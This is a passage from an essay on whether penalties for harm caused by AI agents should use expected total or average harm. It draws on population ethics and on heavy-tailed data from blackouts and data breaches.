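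*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* changes the probabilities instead, using the self-indication assumption to cancel the extra weight of the solipsistic case. Readers of the post raised two objections. First, if there might be infinitely many people, the assumption makes Ava certain that there are, so nothing she does can change the average. Second, the problem returns if she gives any credence to other ways of reasoning about her own existence. With Tarsney's numbers, a 1% chance that the assumption is wrong would leave solipsism with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, still ten times the level above which she should help herself.

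If every reply fails, Tarsney thinks we must either reject average utilitarianism or accept that the best way to improve the world is to act selfishly. A penalty designer has an easier choice, because one can use an average in a formula without holding that averages are what ultimately matter. The designer can change the formula when it gives bad results.

### Large fixed backgrounds

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, by Tarsney and Thomas, shows that averages rank actions much as totals do when there is a large background population of unaffected people. This seems to conflict with the claim that small populations dominate an expected average. The result holds because the background population makes the denominator nearly the same for every action. If one action harms ten people, another harms a thousand, and a million others are unaffected, the two denominators differ by only about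 0.1%.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that the two approaches converge on the relative sizes of differences between outcomes as well as their order. The sizes matter under uncertainty because expected value depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. In one illustration, they calculate how much average welfare a current generation of 10¹⁰ people should give up per unit of reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that would prevent a future population of 10¹⁷. The additive view gives 20 million. Average utilitarianism gives about 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with a background of 10¹³, and almost exactly 20 million with a background of 10²⁰.

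However, the two papers don't conflict, because the result for uncertain choices requires certainty that a large enough background population exists. Ava is almost sure that 10¹⁸ others exist, but the possibility that they don't exist determines her choice.

The robot has the same difficulty, because its 10,000 office workers are present in only one of the two cases. Suppose it also counted the 100,000 residents of the surrounding district, who are there on both holidays and working days. Harm to a guard would then count only 10% more than harm to an office worker, instead of 5,000 times as much, and the robot would vent into the loading bay.

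### Variable-value views

Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between totals and averages. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises at first and then levels off below a fixed ceiling. When the population is small, the function can be nearly proportional to its size, so the product behaves like a total. When the population is large, the function barely changes, and the product behaves like an average. Tarsney tests this example, where n is the number of individuals:

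g(n) = 1 − 1 / (1 + n/10⁹)

This function levels off once the population is well above a billion. It gives a one-person world about a billionth of the weight of a very populous world, which is enough to make Ava help others. But Tarsney describes another agent, Valerie, who believes 10²² individuals exist if solipsism is false. She can take one unit for herself or give one unit to each of a thousand others. Helping herself has an expected value of about 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 10⁻¹⁹ for helping the others, so her own interests count at least 10,000 times as much as anyone else's.

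The function helps only up to a point. It equals n/(n + 10⁹), so multiplying average welfare by it gives total welfare divided by n + 10⁹. This is the average welfare of a population made up of the n real individuals and a billion imaginary ones with zero welfare. The imaginary individuals are a background population in every case, even under solipsism, but a billion is too few when the real population might be 10²².

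A designer can use the same device in a penalty by dividing total harm by M + K, where K is a fixed number of imaginary people who suffer no harm. With K at 1,000, harm to a guard counts 11 times as much as harm to an office worker, and the robot vents into the loading bay. As K grows, the ranking of actions approaches the ranking by expected total harm.

A comment on the forum post *concerns with difference making risk aversion* objects to choosing such a constant to fit one's beliefs about how many beings exist. It calls this motivated reasoning and adds that egoism returns if the number turns out to be much larger. The first objection is weak against a designer, who can reasonably choose K to suit the buildings where the robot works. The second still applies, because a K chosen for offices would be far too small for an agent that works on a service with a hundred million users.

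### Rank-discounted views

Rank-discounted views give the most weight to whoever is worst off. They put everyone in order from worst off to best off and calculate

β · x₁ + β² · x₂ + β³ · x₃ + …

where x₁ is the welfare of the worst-off individual and β is a number between 0 and 1. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a view of this kind for policies that affect population size, such as climate policy.

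Tarsney finds that small populations dominate these views even more than they dominate averages. He sets β at 0.99999 and imagines that Ragnar can give one unit to himself or one unit to each of a million others. If solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ individuals, and none of the million is among the billion worst off, so their benefits together count for less than 10⁻⁴³³⁷. If solipsism is true, Ragnar is the worst-off individual and his benefit gets almost full weight. Even if the probability of solipsism is only one in a billion, his benefit counts for about 10⁻⁹ in expectation. A β much closer to 1 would avoid this, but would make the view almost the same as adding up welfare.

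Tarsney combines rank discounting with ordinary expected values. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, developed a separate rule for risky choices, so Tarsney's result does not automatically apply to their full theory. *Evaluating intergenerational risks* derives that rule partly from stochastic dominance, which favors one prospect over another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every outcome level and a higher chance of reaching some level.

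In a penalty, the effect depends on what the designer ranks. Suppose the robot ranks people by welfare and β is 0.999. Harm to the worse-off of the two guards then counts about 150 times as much as harm to the 5,000th worst-off office worker. With β at 0.99, it counts more than 10²¹ times as much.

If the robot ranks people by how much they are about to lose, those who lose nothing come last and add nothing, so how many of them are present no longer matters. But extra victims soon count for little. If β is 0.99 and each victim loses 1 unit, the penalty is about 63 for a hundred victims and about 99 for any number above a thousand. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum weight. If no weight falls below a tenth, no harm counts more than ten times as much as another of the same size, and the penalty keeps growing with the number of victims. Tarsney and Thomas show that a rank-discounted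 view with such a minimum comes to agree with total utilitarianism when the background population is large.

### What carries over to penalties

Ava's reasoning leads to egoism because her own welfare is part of the average. A side-effect penalty leaves out the agent's own welfare, so the agent favors the people it is most sure exist instead of itself. Suppose a server has 100,000 accounts, and an agent has just exchanged messages with the owner of one of them but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that all the others are dummies. If it minimizes the expected average harm to real account holders, harm to the person it has heard from counts about 100 times as much as harm to anyone else.

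The problem is smaller if the denominator includes only people the action affects. The robot's expected average is then 0.01 for the loading bay and 0.99 for the stairwell, so it makes the better choice. But it would give the stairwell the same penalty if 4,000 people were on the stairs. Small groups can still dominate, too, when people share a fixed loss. In the earlier example of a wasted fund with 10 or 1,000 owners, the two cases were equally likely, but the ten-owner case supplied 99% of the expected average loss.

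Limiting the denominator in time also helps. One version of average utilitarianism that Tarsney discusses takes the average at each moment and adds these averages over time, so the denominator is the number of individuals alive now. With 10¹¹ mammals alive, Ava would help others, but her own interests would still count about a hundred times as much as anyone else's.

The surest remedy is for the robot to divide total harm by the same number in every case, such as the building's licensed capacity. Its expected average then ranks actions exactly as the expected total does. A milder remedy is to divide by a set minimum, such as 1,000, whenever fewer people are present. Harm to a guard then counts ten times as much as harm to an office worker.

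A fixed denominator is also harder to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in another galaxy who breed huge numbers of animals with bland lives to make average utilitarians in this one act like total utilitarians. Manipulation could be much easier on a server. If someone adds 900,000 idle accounts to a server with 100,000, and the agent counts them as people, the average penalty for a given harm falls to a tenth while the task reward stays the same.

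But with a fixed denominator, the penalty for harming everyone grows with the number of people, and avoiding that growth may have been the appeal of an average. Under a true average, harming everyone in the building by 1 unit incurs the same penalty whether there are two people or 10,000. With a fixed denominator, the penalty is 5,000 times as large when there are 10,000. No choice of denominator avoids this conflict, because if harming one person incurs the same penalty in both buildings, harming everyone must incur a larger penalty in the building with more people.

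## Arguments for penalising the total or the average under uncertainty

Most arguments for totals or averages come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Some of these arguments are weaker for harm than for welfare, and others are stronger.

### Three arguments for averages

One argument against penalising the total is that the number of people affected should not by itself settle which outcome is better. Greaves and Ord explain in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that adding up welfare leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of people living very well, some far larger world of lives barely worth living is better. Adding up harm leads to a similar problem. Suppose a crippling injury counts as 1,000 units of harm and a moment's delay as 0.001. Crippling ten people then totals 10,000 units and delaying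 a hundred million people totals 100,000, so an agent that minimises the total would choose to cripple the ten.

Trivial losses plausibly should not outweigh grave ones, but averaging is a poor way to ensure this. If all these people use the same service, averaging over everyone present divides both totals by the same number, so it ranks the two actions the same way the total does. Averaging over only the people affected protects the ten, but it also lets an agent that has caused large harms lower its penalty by adding small harms to other people. A designer can instead weight harms by severity and then add them. If losses are squared before they are added, the ten injuries total 10 million and the delays total 100.

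Enough delays would still outweigh the injuries. The designer can prevent this by using a kind of total described in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020). The designer sums grave and trivial losses separately and uses the trivial sum only to break ties. The drawback is that any chance of an injury, however small, then outranks any number of delays.

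A second argument for the average is that it doesn't require comparing existence with non-existence. Using a total requires choosing a level of welfare at which adding someone makes the outcome neither better nor worse. An average uses only the welfare of people who exist, which Gustafsson and Spears give as part of the motivation for it. The total penalty makes the comparison implicitly, because someone who does not exist in a given case adds zero to the sum, just as an unharmed person does.

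A standard objection to averagism is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few people with negative welfare can be better than adding many people with low positive welfare. Gustafsson and Spears note that an averagist can deny that negative welfare means anything, since the zero point seems to require a comparison with non-existence. A penalty designer can't give this answer, because harm has a zero point at the baseline. If ten people each lose 5 units, adding one unharmed person lowers the average loss to about 4.5, while adding ten people who each lose 1 unit lowers it to 3, so an agent penalised for the average would prefer to add the ten harmed people.

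### The veil of ignorance

The third argument for averages comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in 1953 that we judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational person behind this "veil of ignorance" would maximize expected welfare, which is the society's average welfare. But when the population is fixed, the average and the total rank outcomes the same way, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

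When the population varies, the result depends on how the chooser treats the possibility of not existing. McCarthy and colleagues find it far from obvious how to interpret the veil in such cases. Their example also works for harm. One action is equally likely to leave a single bystander unharmed or to harm two bystanders by 12 units each. Another action is certain to harm one bystander. The table shows how large the certain harm must be for the two actions to be equally bad.

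| What the chooser behind the veil does | Resulting penalty | Equally bad certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learns which case is real, then becomes a random person in it | Expected average | 6 |
| Becomes a random person from all the cases pooled together | Ratio | 8 |
| Becomes a random possible person and takes that person's expected loss if present | Ex-ante average | 9 |
| Becomes a random possible person and counts absence as no loss | Expected total | 12 |

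According to Gustafsson and Spears, Harsanyi endorsed the expected average in the 1980s but seemed to defend the ex-ante average in letters to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

McCarthy and colleagues narrow the choice with three premises:

- *Anteriority*: two options are equally good if each possible person faces the same chances in both, including the chance of not existing.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if everyone in a group is certain to share the same fate, the options rank for the group as they do for one person.
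- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: exchanging people's places in one branch of a gamble makes no difference.

These premises provably require us to rank options as we would for a single individual with an equal chance of facing each possible person's prospects. This is a veil of ignorance in which the chooser may turn out not to exist.

This veil rules out the expected average, which violates Anteriority, and the ex-ante average, which violates Two-Stage Anonymity. That leaves the ratio and the expected total. The argument for the total needs a further premise, strong independence, which requires that a preference between two prospects still hold when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. The ratio violates this premise. An averagist who relies on the veil can therefore keep the ratio, but will sometimes choose an option with higher average harm in every case.

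### An example against the expected average

The main argument for totals is that each person's prospects should count independently of how many other people there are. Gustafsson and Spears show how the expected average violates this. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and Ann has a welfare of 1 in the first and does not exist in the second, under either option. Bob exists in both cases. Option A gives him a welfare of 1 in the first case and 7 in the second, while option B gives him 9 and 1. Bob's expected welfare is higher under B (5 rather than 4) and Ann is unaffected, yet the expected average is higher under A (4 rather than 3).

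Only Bob has anything at stake. A gives him an even chance of welfare 1 or 7, and B gives him an even chance of 1 or 9, so B is better for him however cautious he is. But expected average welfare is 4 under A and 3 under B, so an averagist chooses A.

For a penalty, the numbers become losses, and B is now the worse option for Bob.

| | Case 1 (50%) | Case 2 (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
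| Ann's loss, either option | 1 | absent | |
| Bob's loss under A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Bob's loss under B | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Average harm under A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average harm under B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total harm under A | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Total harm under B | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

An agent that minimizes the expected average picks B, while one that minimizes the expected total picks A. The ratio penalty is also lower for A, at 3 against about 3.7. The expected average gives the wrong answer because Ann's presence in the first case halves the weight of Bob's loss there. An agent that minimizes it therefore prefers that Bob suffer his large loss when Ann is present, although this doesn't benefit her.

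Penalising the expected average can even lead to an option that is worse for both Ann and Bob. If Ann lost 2 units under B instead of 1, the expected average for B would rise only to 3.25, still below the 4 for A. If Bob lost 7 under B instead of 9, he and Ann would each have the same chances under both options. The expected average would still be lower for B, at 2.5 compared with 4 for A, which violates Anteriority.

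One defense of the averagist's choice of A in the original example appeals to equality. In the first case, Ann and Bob are equally well off under A, while under B he has 9 and she has 1. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, acknowledge that an egalitarian might accept a worse prospect for Bob in return for equality. This defense fails for the penalty because the agent chooses B, which is both worse for Bob and less equal. Under B, Bob loses 9 and Ann loses 1, while under A each would lose 1.

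An averagist can still argue that we should judge an action by taking the average in each possible case and weighting those averages by the probabilities of the cases. This position is consistent, but it implies that a choice can be right even if it makes somebody worse off and benefits nobody.

### Averaging each person's expectation first

The ex-ante average, which takes each person's expected loss before averaging over people, avoids this mistake. Ann's expected loss is 1 under both options, and Bob's is 4 under A and 5 under B. The ex-ante average is therefore 2.5 for A and 3 for B, so the agent chooses A.

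But it violates statewise dominance. In the earlier example from Gustafsson and Spears, it favors B even though average harm is higher under B in both cases. Option A has both people present in the first case and only Bob in the second, while option B has only Ann in the first and both in the second.

The error arises because the method gives a person present in one case as much weight as a person present in both. Under A, Ann's figure comes entirely from the first case and Bob's comes half from each, so the first case supplies three quarters of the weight. Under B, it supplies only one quarter, because the person who may be absent is missing from the first case. The choice of action therefore changes how much each case counts, even though both remain equally likely.

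Using the worst-off person's expected loss instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. In the same example, that expected loss is 5 under A and 4 under B, even though the largest individual loss is also higher under B in both cases (6 against 5, and 2 against 1).

### What the theorems assume

Several theorems derive a rule of ranking options by expected totals, or a similar rule, from more basic premises. They build on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that society ranks risky options by expected value, and that an option is better if it has higher expected welfare for somebody and lower for nobody. He showed that society must then maximize a weighted sum of individual welfare. He considered only a fixed population, so his theorem does not distinguish totals from averages.

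Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, gave characterizations for uncertain populations. The rules they arrived at maximize

E[ Σ (g(uᵢ) − g(c)) ]

where the sum covers the people who exist in each case and uᵢ is the welfare of person i. The function g can give extra weight to people who are badly off. The critical level c is the welfare at which adding a person makes no difference to the value of an outcome. With c at zero and no extra weighting, the formula is expected total welfare. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem*, later extended Harsanyi's own theorem to populations of uncertain size.

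The traditional derivation of such formulas, for cases without risk, assumes that the existence of unaffected people never matters to a comparison. Averagists reject this assumption, so Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, looked for other derivations and found three.

The first argument relies on the principle that it is better to give higher welfare to the possible people who are more likely to exist. For harms, this means the larger of two losses should fall on the person less likely to exist. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of being present, always with nine people who lose nothing, and Bob has a 25% chance of being present, always alone. One must lose 10 units if present and the other 5. The expected total loss is 5 if Bob bears the larger loss and 6.25 if Ann does. The expected average loss is 2.75 if Bob bears it and 1.75 if Ann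 does, so an agent that minimises the expected average gives the larger loss to Ann, who is twice as likely to be present.

Another argument combines two premises. The first is neutrality about risk to numbers, which means that ten billion equally good lives are exactly as valuable as an even chance of five or fifteen billion such lives. Averagists can accept this, as Spears and Zuber point out in the journal version, *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022), though variable-value views cannot. The second premise is that people who certainly exist and face no risk shouldn't affect how we rank options for everybody else. Averagists must reject this one. If we extend the example of Ann and Bob's losses to include three people who are present in both cases and lose nothing, the expected average loss becomes 1.075 for A and 1.125 for B. The agent then switches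 from B to A, even though the choice makes no difference to the three added people.

The remaining route starts from a ranking of prospects for a population of one and requires the ranking for larger populations to respect it.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive the same formula, an expected sum with a critical level, without assuming that either society or individuals maximize expected value. Their main premises are statewise dominance and a principle that, roughly, an option is better if it improves the chances of someone who is sure to exist, worsens nobody's, and changes nothing for people who may not exist. The other premises are mostly technical, such as requiring a complete ranking of outcomes that are certain and treating people interchangeably.

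Part of the argument is easiest to see with a fixed population. Suppose we have shown that, under certainty, only the sum of losses matters. Then the following four situations, each with two equally likely cases, are equally bad.

| | Case 1: Ann, Bob | Case 2: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Regroup losses within each case | 4, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Exchange Bob's two outcomes | 4, 6 | 0, 0 |
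| Regroup again | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

Regrouping leaves the sum in each case unchanged, so statewise dominance permits it. Exchanging Bob's outcomes between equally likely cases doesn't change his chances of each outcome. These two steps reduce any pattern of losses to a single loss in one case, equal to the sum of the losses over both people and both cases. Because the cases are equally likely, comparing options by this sum is the same as comparing their expected totals.

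Egalitarians object to the exchange. In an example from the economist Roger Myerson, restated here as losses, Ann and Bob have even odds of both losing 1 unit or both losing nothing under one option. Under the other, exactly one of them loses 1 unit. Each person has the same chances under both options, but the second always produces inequality. Gustafsson and colleagues don't assume that the two options are equally good when the population varies, because their principle moves the outcomes of everyone who is certain to exist between cases in the same way. Their premises together still imply that the options are equally good, so an egalitarian has to reject at least one premise.

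The expected average satisfies every premise in this theorem except the principle about people who are sure to exist, which it violates in the example of Ann and Bob. An averagist would therefore reject that principle.

### When the bystanders exist anyway

Some of the disagreement disappears when the bystanders exist whatever the agent does and only their number is unknown, as with the people on a server.

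If the same people exist in each case under every option, the critical level does not affect how the options rank, because subtracting g(c) for each person takes the same amount from every option. A designer who accepts one of these theorems therefore need not decide how good a life must be to be worth adding. The argument that averages avoid comparisons with non-existence also does not apply, because someone who is not on the server is elsewhere and unharmed, and recording that person's harm as zero is accurate.

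The objection to the expected average still holds, but it depends on whom the designer counts. Suppose Ann exists in both cases but is on the server only in the first. If the agent averages over both people, whether or not they are on the server, the expected average is 2.25 for A and 2.75 for B, and it correctly chooses A. If it averages only over people on the server, the expected average is 4 for A and 3 for B, as before, and it chooses B. The designer can't defend choosing B by saying that Ann's existence and nonexistence are incomparable, because she exists in both cases and her losses are the same under both options.

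If the designer can list everyone an action might reach, the population is effectively fixed. The theorem that Gustafsson and colleagues prove for fixed populations then implies that the penalty must be an expected sum, possibly with losses weighted by severity. Dividing that sum by the length of the list doesn't change how actions rank, so someone who favours penalising the average can accept the result too.

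Often, though, the agent can't list the people affected. An account may belong to a real person or to nobody, so the population differs between the possibilities the agent considers. The principle about people who are sure to exist still applies, because it only compares options that leave the same people in each case. But it gives a direct answer only if at least one person is sure to exist. If every account might be a dummy, the designer needs either Anteriority, which covers people who may not exist, or the theorem's full set of premises. Accepting the full set also commits the designer to ranking populations of different sizes, which there may otherwise be no reason to do.

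An averagist can therefore resist more easily when the agent knows least. Still, an account being doubtful rather than certain is a weak reason to change the rule. If each real account holder would lose one unit, it is hard to see why one person's loss should matter less because other accounts turn out to be real too.

### Hedging between the two views

A designer who is unsure whether to penalise the total or the average might naturally combine them by weighting each view by how likely it is to be right, which Greaves and Ord call maximising expected moral value. They show that as the number of people grows, this method comes to give the same answers as the total view, even when that view has very little weight.

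The simplest case adds one person with a good but below-average life to a population. The total view values the addition at that person's welfare, however many others there are. The average view counts it as a loss, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows. In a large enough population, even a tiny weight on the total view makes the addition count as good overall. If the designer also gives weight to other critical-level views, the combined verdict in a large population matches a critical-level view whose level is the weighted mean of all their levels.

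The same drift occurs with harm. Suppose one action harms ten people by 3 units each and another harms n people by 1 unit each. The second action always has the lower average harm among those affected, but it has the lower total only if n is below 30. If the average has a weight of 99% and the total a weight of 1%, the mixed penalty is 3.27 for the first action and 0.99 + 0.01n for the second, so the agent switches to the first action once n exceeds 228. If n is uncertain, the penalty depends on its expected value, and a one in a thousand chance of a million victims is enough to push that above 228.

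The result depends heavily on how the designer puts the two penalties on a common scale. Greaves and Ord illustrate this with 4 people at an average welfare of 50 and 16 people at an average of 25. With equal weights on both views, the larger population wins, because its total is higher by 200 and its average is lower by only 25. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units, and multiplying its figures by a million makes the smaller population win. In the harm example, dividing the total penalty by 1,000 before mixing raises the threshold from 228 victims to about 198,000, so the drift towards the total still happens, but only with far more victims.

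Greaves and Ord estimate that the effect could matter in practice. In one calculation, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its welfare to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If a million more years of human history are at stake, the sacrifice's net benefit on the total view is 99 times its net cost on a view that counts only existing people. A weight of about 1% on the total view is then enough to favor the sacrifice. They regard this as more like buying insurance than acting on absurdly small probabilities, because they think nobody should be much less than 1% confident in the total view. They accept that some readers will take the result as a reason to reject the method.

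That reaction is more reasonable for a penalty. The designer may have included the average to stop the number of people from dominating the result, and the mixture fails to do this when the number is largest. The designer could fix this by scaling the two penalties so that the difference between the best and worst outcomes is the same for both. If at most a million people could each lose at most 10 units, this means dividing the total by a million. Each penalty then keeps its influence, but the designer has to know the largest number of people an action could affect. If that number has no upper limit, the total has no worst outcome and can't be scaled this way.

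## Heavy-tailed estimates of how many are affected

An expected total penalty depends on the expected number of people affected, and rare cases can account for most of that number. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software is about to restart a component that other programs share. A restart usually disturbs one or two people, but occasionally it disturbs thousands who rely on the component. A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much or all of its mean. The lognormal distribution in the earlier example always has a finite mean, but some distributions that researchers have fitted to real accidents have heavier tails, and several of those have no finite mean.

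### Power-law tails

The standard model of a very heavy tail is the power law. It sets the probability that an action affects more than n people at

P(N > n) = (m/n)ᵃ

for any n of at least m. Here m is the smallest number in the tail and a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. When a is 1, an event ten times as large is one tenth as likely.

We can see when the mean is infinite by dividing the cases into bands of 1 to 10 people, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Each step up multiplies the number of people by ten and divides the probability by 10ᵃ. If a is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the one before, and the mean is a·m/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the one before, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the square of the number of people, which grows a hundredfold with each step, so the variance is infinite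 if a is 2 or less.

A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum of one person has a mean of 11, although half of all cases affect fewer than two people and 93% affect fewer than 11. The top fraction q of cases accounts for q^(1 − 1/a) of the mean, where a is the exponent. The top 1% therefore accounts for about 66% of the mean, and the top one in a million accounts for 28%. With an exponent of 2, the top 1% would account for only 10%.

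With an exponent of 0.7 and the same minimum, half of all cases still affect fewer than three people, but the mean is infinite. No real accident can affect infinitely many people, so a designer might count every case above some cut-off as exactly at the cut-off. The expected number of people affected then depends on the cut-off.

| Largest number counted | Expected number affected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 |
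| 1 million | 208 |
| 8 billion | about 3,100 |

Each tenfold increase in the cut-off roughly doubles the expected number of people affected. With a loss of one unit per person, the penalty is 208 if the designer thinks an accident could reach at most a million people, and 3,100 if the designer thinks it could reach the whole world. Yet only about one case in 16,000 affects more than a million people.

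The expected average penalty doesn't have this problem. Even when the people affected share a fixed loss L, the penalty is L · a/(a + 1), or 0.41 L with an exponent of 0.7. The ratio penalty for the same loss still depends on the cut-off. It is L/208 when the cut-off is a million people and L/3,100 when it is 8 billion.

### Power cuts

Blackouts provide some of the best data on how many people a single failure affects. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, examined 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002. The mean was about 254,000 customers, and the largest blackout affected 7.5 million, or 14% of the total. A power law fits the 59 blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers. The paper reports a probability density exponent of 2.3 ± 0.3, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.3 ± 0.3. If the tail exponent were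 1.0, the bottom of that range, the mean would be infinite.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) narrowed the range in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, using 1,341 events from 2002 to 2018. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.31 ± 0.08 for blackouts affecting more than about 140,000 customers. At that exponent, the largest 1% of those blackouts would account for about a third of the expected number of customers affected.

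They attribute the tail to the sizes of cities. The populations of American cities have a tail exponent of 1.37, and when a blackout is enormous, the reason is usually that it cuts off one enormous city. In their model, the exponent of blackout sizes matches that of city sizes, whatever the details of the grid. But the match requires a large enough network. In a simulation of the German grid, with fewer than 600 nodes and fixed city sizes, no power-law tail appeared.

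An agent that breaks one of many services could create a similar tail, because some services have far more users than others. Clauset and colleagues also examined one day of visits by America Online customers to about 120,000 websites. The average site received about ten visits and the busiest about 130,000, or 11% of the total. They rejected a pure power law for these data and found that one with a cut-off fits better.

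The harm from a blackout also depends on how long it lasts. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured the customer minutes lost in each event at five American utilities. The tail exponents were 0.71, 0.74, 0.83, 1.07 and 1.44, so a pure power law gives three of the five an infinite mean. (*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds an approximate power law in the number of separate outages per large event, too.)

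A blackout can't last forever, so Ahmad and Dobson also set a ceiling, equal to every customer losing power for a month. That makes the mean finite but still very hard to measure. Under a power law with this ceiling, estimating the mean to within about 10% takes 18,000 to 370,000 large events, depending on the utility, or roughly 450 to 5,000 years of records. If the tail is lognormal instead, the estimate takes only 800 events, or about 20 years of records, for the utility with the lightest tail.

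It is often impossible to tell which curve is right. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution for the blackouts. They warn that two curves can fit the same data equally well but imply very different frequencies for events larger than any seen so far. These events matter most to an expected total penalty.

### Stolen records

Data breaches have even heavier tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal records between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the tail exponent was 0.7, give or take 0.1. The exponent was about the same for businesses, universities, government bodies and medical institutions. If breach sizes have no upper limit, the mean is infinite at this exponent and the few largest breaches dominate the total.

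The size of a breach has an upper limit, because a thief can't take more records than an organization holds. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. They found that the tail exponent had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also found evidence of a maximum of about 200 million records, which made the mean finite. They expected the maximum to grow by half over the next five years.

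The figure of 200 million turned out to be far too low. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) uses data up to September 2017, including a breach of 3 billion records and another of a billion from 2014, before the earlier study stopped collecting data. A designer who had used 200 million as the cut-off for a penalty would have set it at a fifteenth of the size of a breach recorded soon afterwards.

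The 2019 study estimates a tail exponent of about 0.35 for breaches by outside hackers since 2014. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an upper limit fit about equally well, and both fit better than a power law without a limit. To forecast the number of records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues assumed that no single breach could exceed 10 billion records. The median forecast was about 0.5 billion and the mean about 1.6 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion.

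The number of records breached can exceed the number of people affected, since one person can appear in many databases, and the harm may not grow in proportion to the number of records. Wheatley and colleagues report an average cost of $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but only about $1 to $5 per record for those above 50 million. Criminals need a long time to exploit so many records, which gives organizations time to limit the damage. The study cites one analysis in which the total cost grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76, and another in which the power is 0.3.

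This affects the penalty because, if harm grows as Nᵏ, the tail exponent of harm is a/k. With an exponent of 0.7 for records, the first analysis gives 0.92 for cost, so the mean is still infinite. The second gives 2.3, so the mean and variance are finite. These are financial costs, and Wheatley and colleagues caution that the full cost to society is difficult to estimate. Still, the example shows that an agent needs to know both how many people an accident might reach and how harm per head changes with the accident's size.

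These studies show that tail exponents near or below 1 occur in accidents involving shared systems. None of them is about AI agents, so a designer can't simply copy their exponents into a penalty.

### Learning from past cases

An agent that learns the expected number from experience will usually underestimate it. Suppose the number of people disturbed by a restart follows the power law with exponent 1.1, so the true mean is 11. Half of this comes from restarts that disturb more than 1,000 people, which occur about once in 2,000 restarts. After 500 restarts, there is a 78% chance that the agent has never seen one. In that case, its estimate will average about 5.5, half the true mean.

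When a large case arrives, the estimate jumps. One restart that affects 10,000 people would raise an average over 500 restarts by about 20, which would move an agent's penalty for restarts from half the right level to more than twice the right level. More data corrects this slowly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many cases when the variance is finite, but about 2,000 times as many with an exponent of 1.1.

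When the exponent is 0.7, there is no true mean for the average to approach. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total number of stolen records grows as time to the power of 1.4 even if breaches become no more frequent, because a longer period tends to include larger breaches. The average per breach therefore tends to rise. If an agent used this average in its penalty, ten times as much experience would typically multiply the penalty by about 2.7, even though its actions were no more dangerous.

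### Comparing two infinite penalties

If doing nothing has a finite penalty, any action with an infinite expected total penalty ranks below it, whatever the task reward. If every available action has an infinite penalty, the agent can't rank them by subtraction, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

The problem disappears if the actions share the same risk. Suppose two plans both restart the login service, and the second also disturbs ten more people by one unit each. The second plan's harm is ten units higher in every case. The agent can subtract case by case and find an expected difference of ten, even though each plan's expected harm is infinite.

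This doesn't work when the risks are separate. Suppose the agent must restart either the login service or the payment service. The number of people affected has a tail exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of one for the login service, and an exponent of 0.9 and a minimum of 20 for the payment service. Both means are infinite, and so is the expected amount by which each action could turn out worse than the other. Setting a cut-off gives an answer, but which restart it favors depends on where the cut-off is set.

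| Largest number counted | Login service | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 208 | 410 |
| 8 billion | about 3,100 | about 1,270 |

The agent restarts the login service when the cut-off is a million people but switches to the payment service when it is 8 billion, because the login service has the heavier tail. The agent is unlikely to learn from its observations which cut-off to use.

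### The optimiser's curse

Even when the means are finite, choosing the action with the lowest estimated penalty introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value is overestimated. The effect shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. This pattern remained in their 2007 correction to the paper, which replaced some faulty simulation results.

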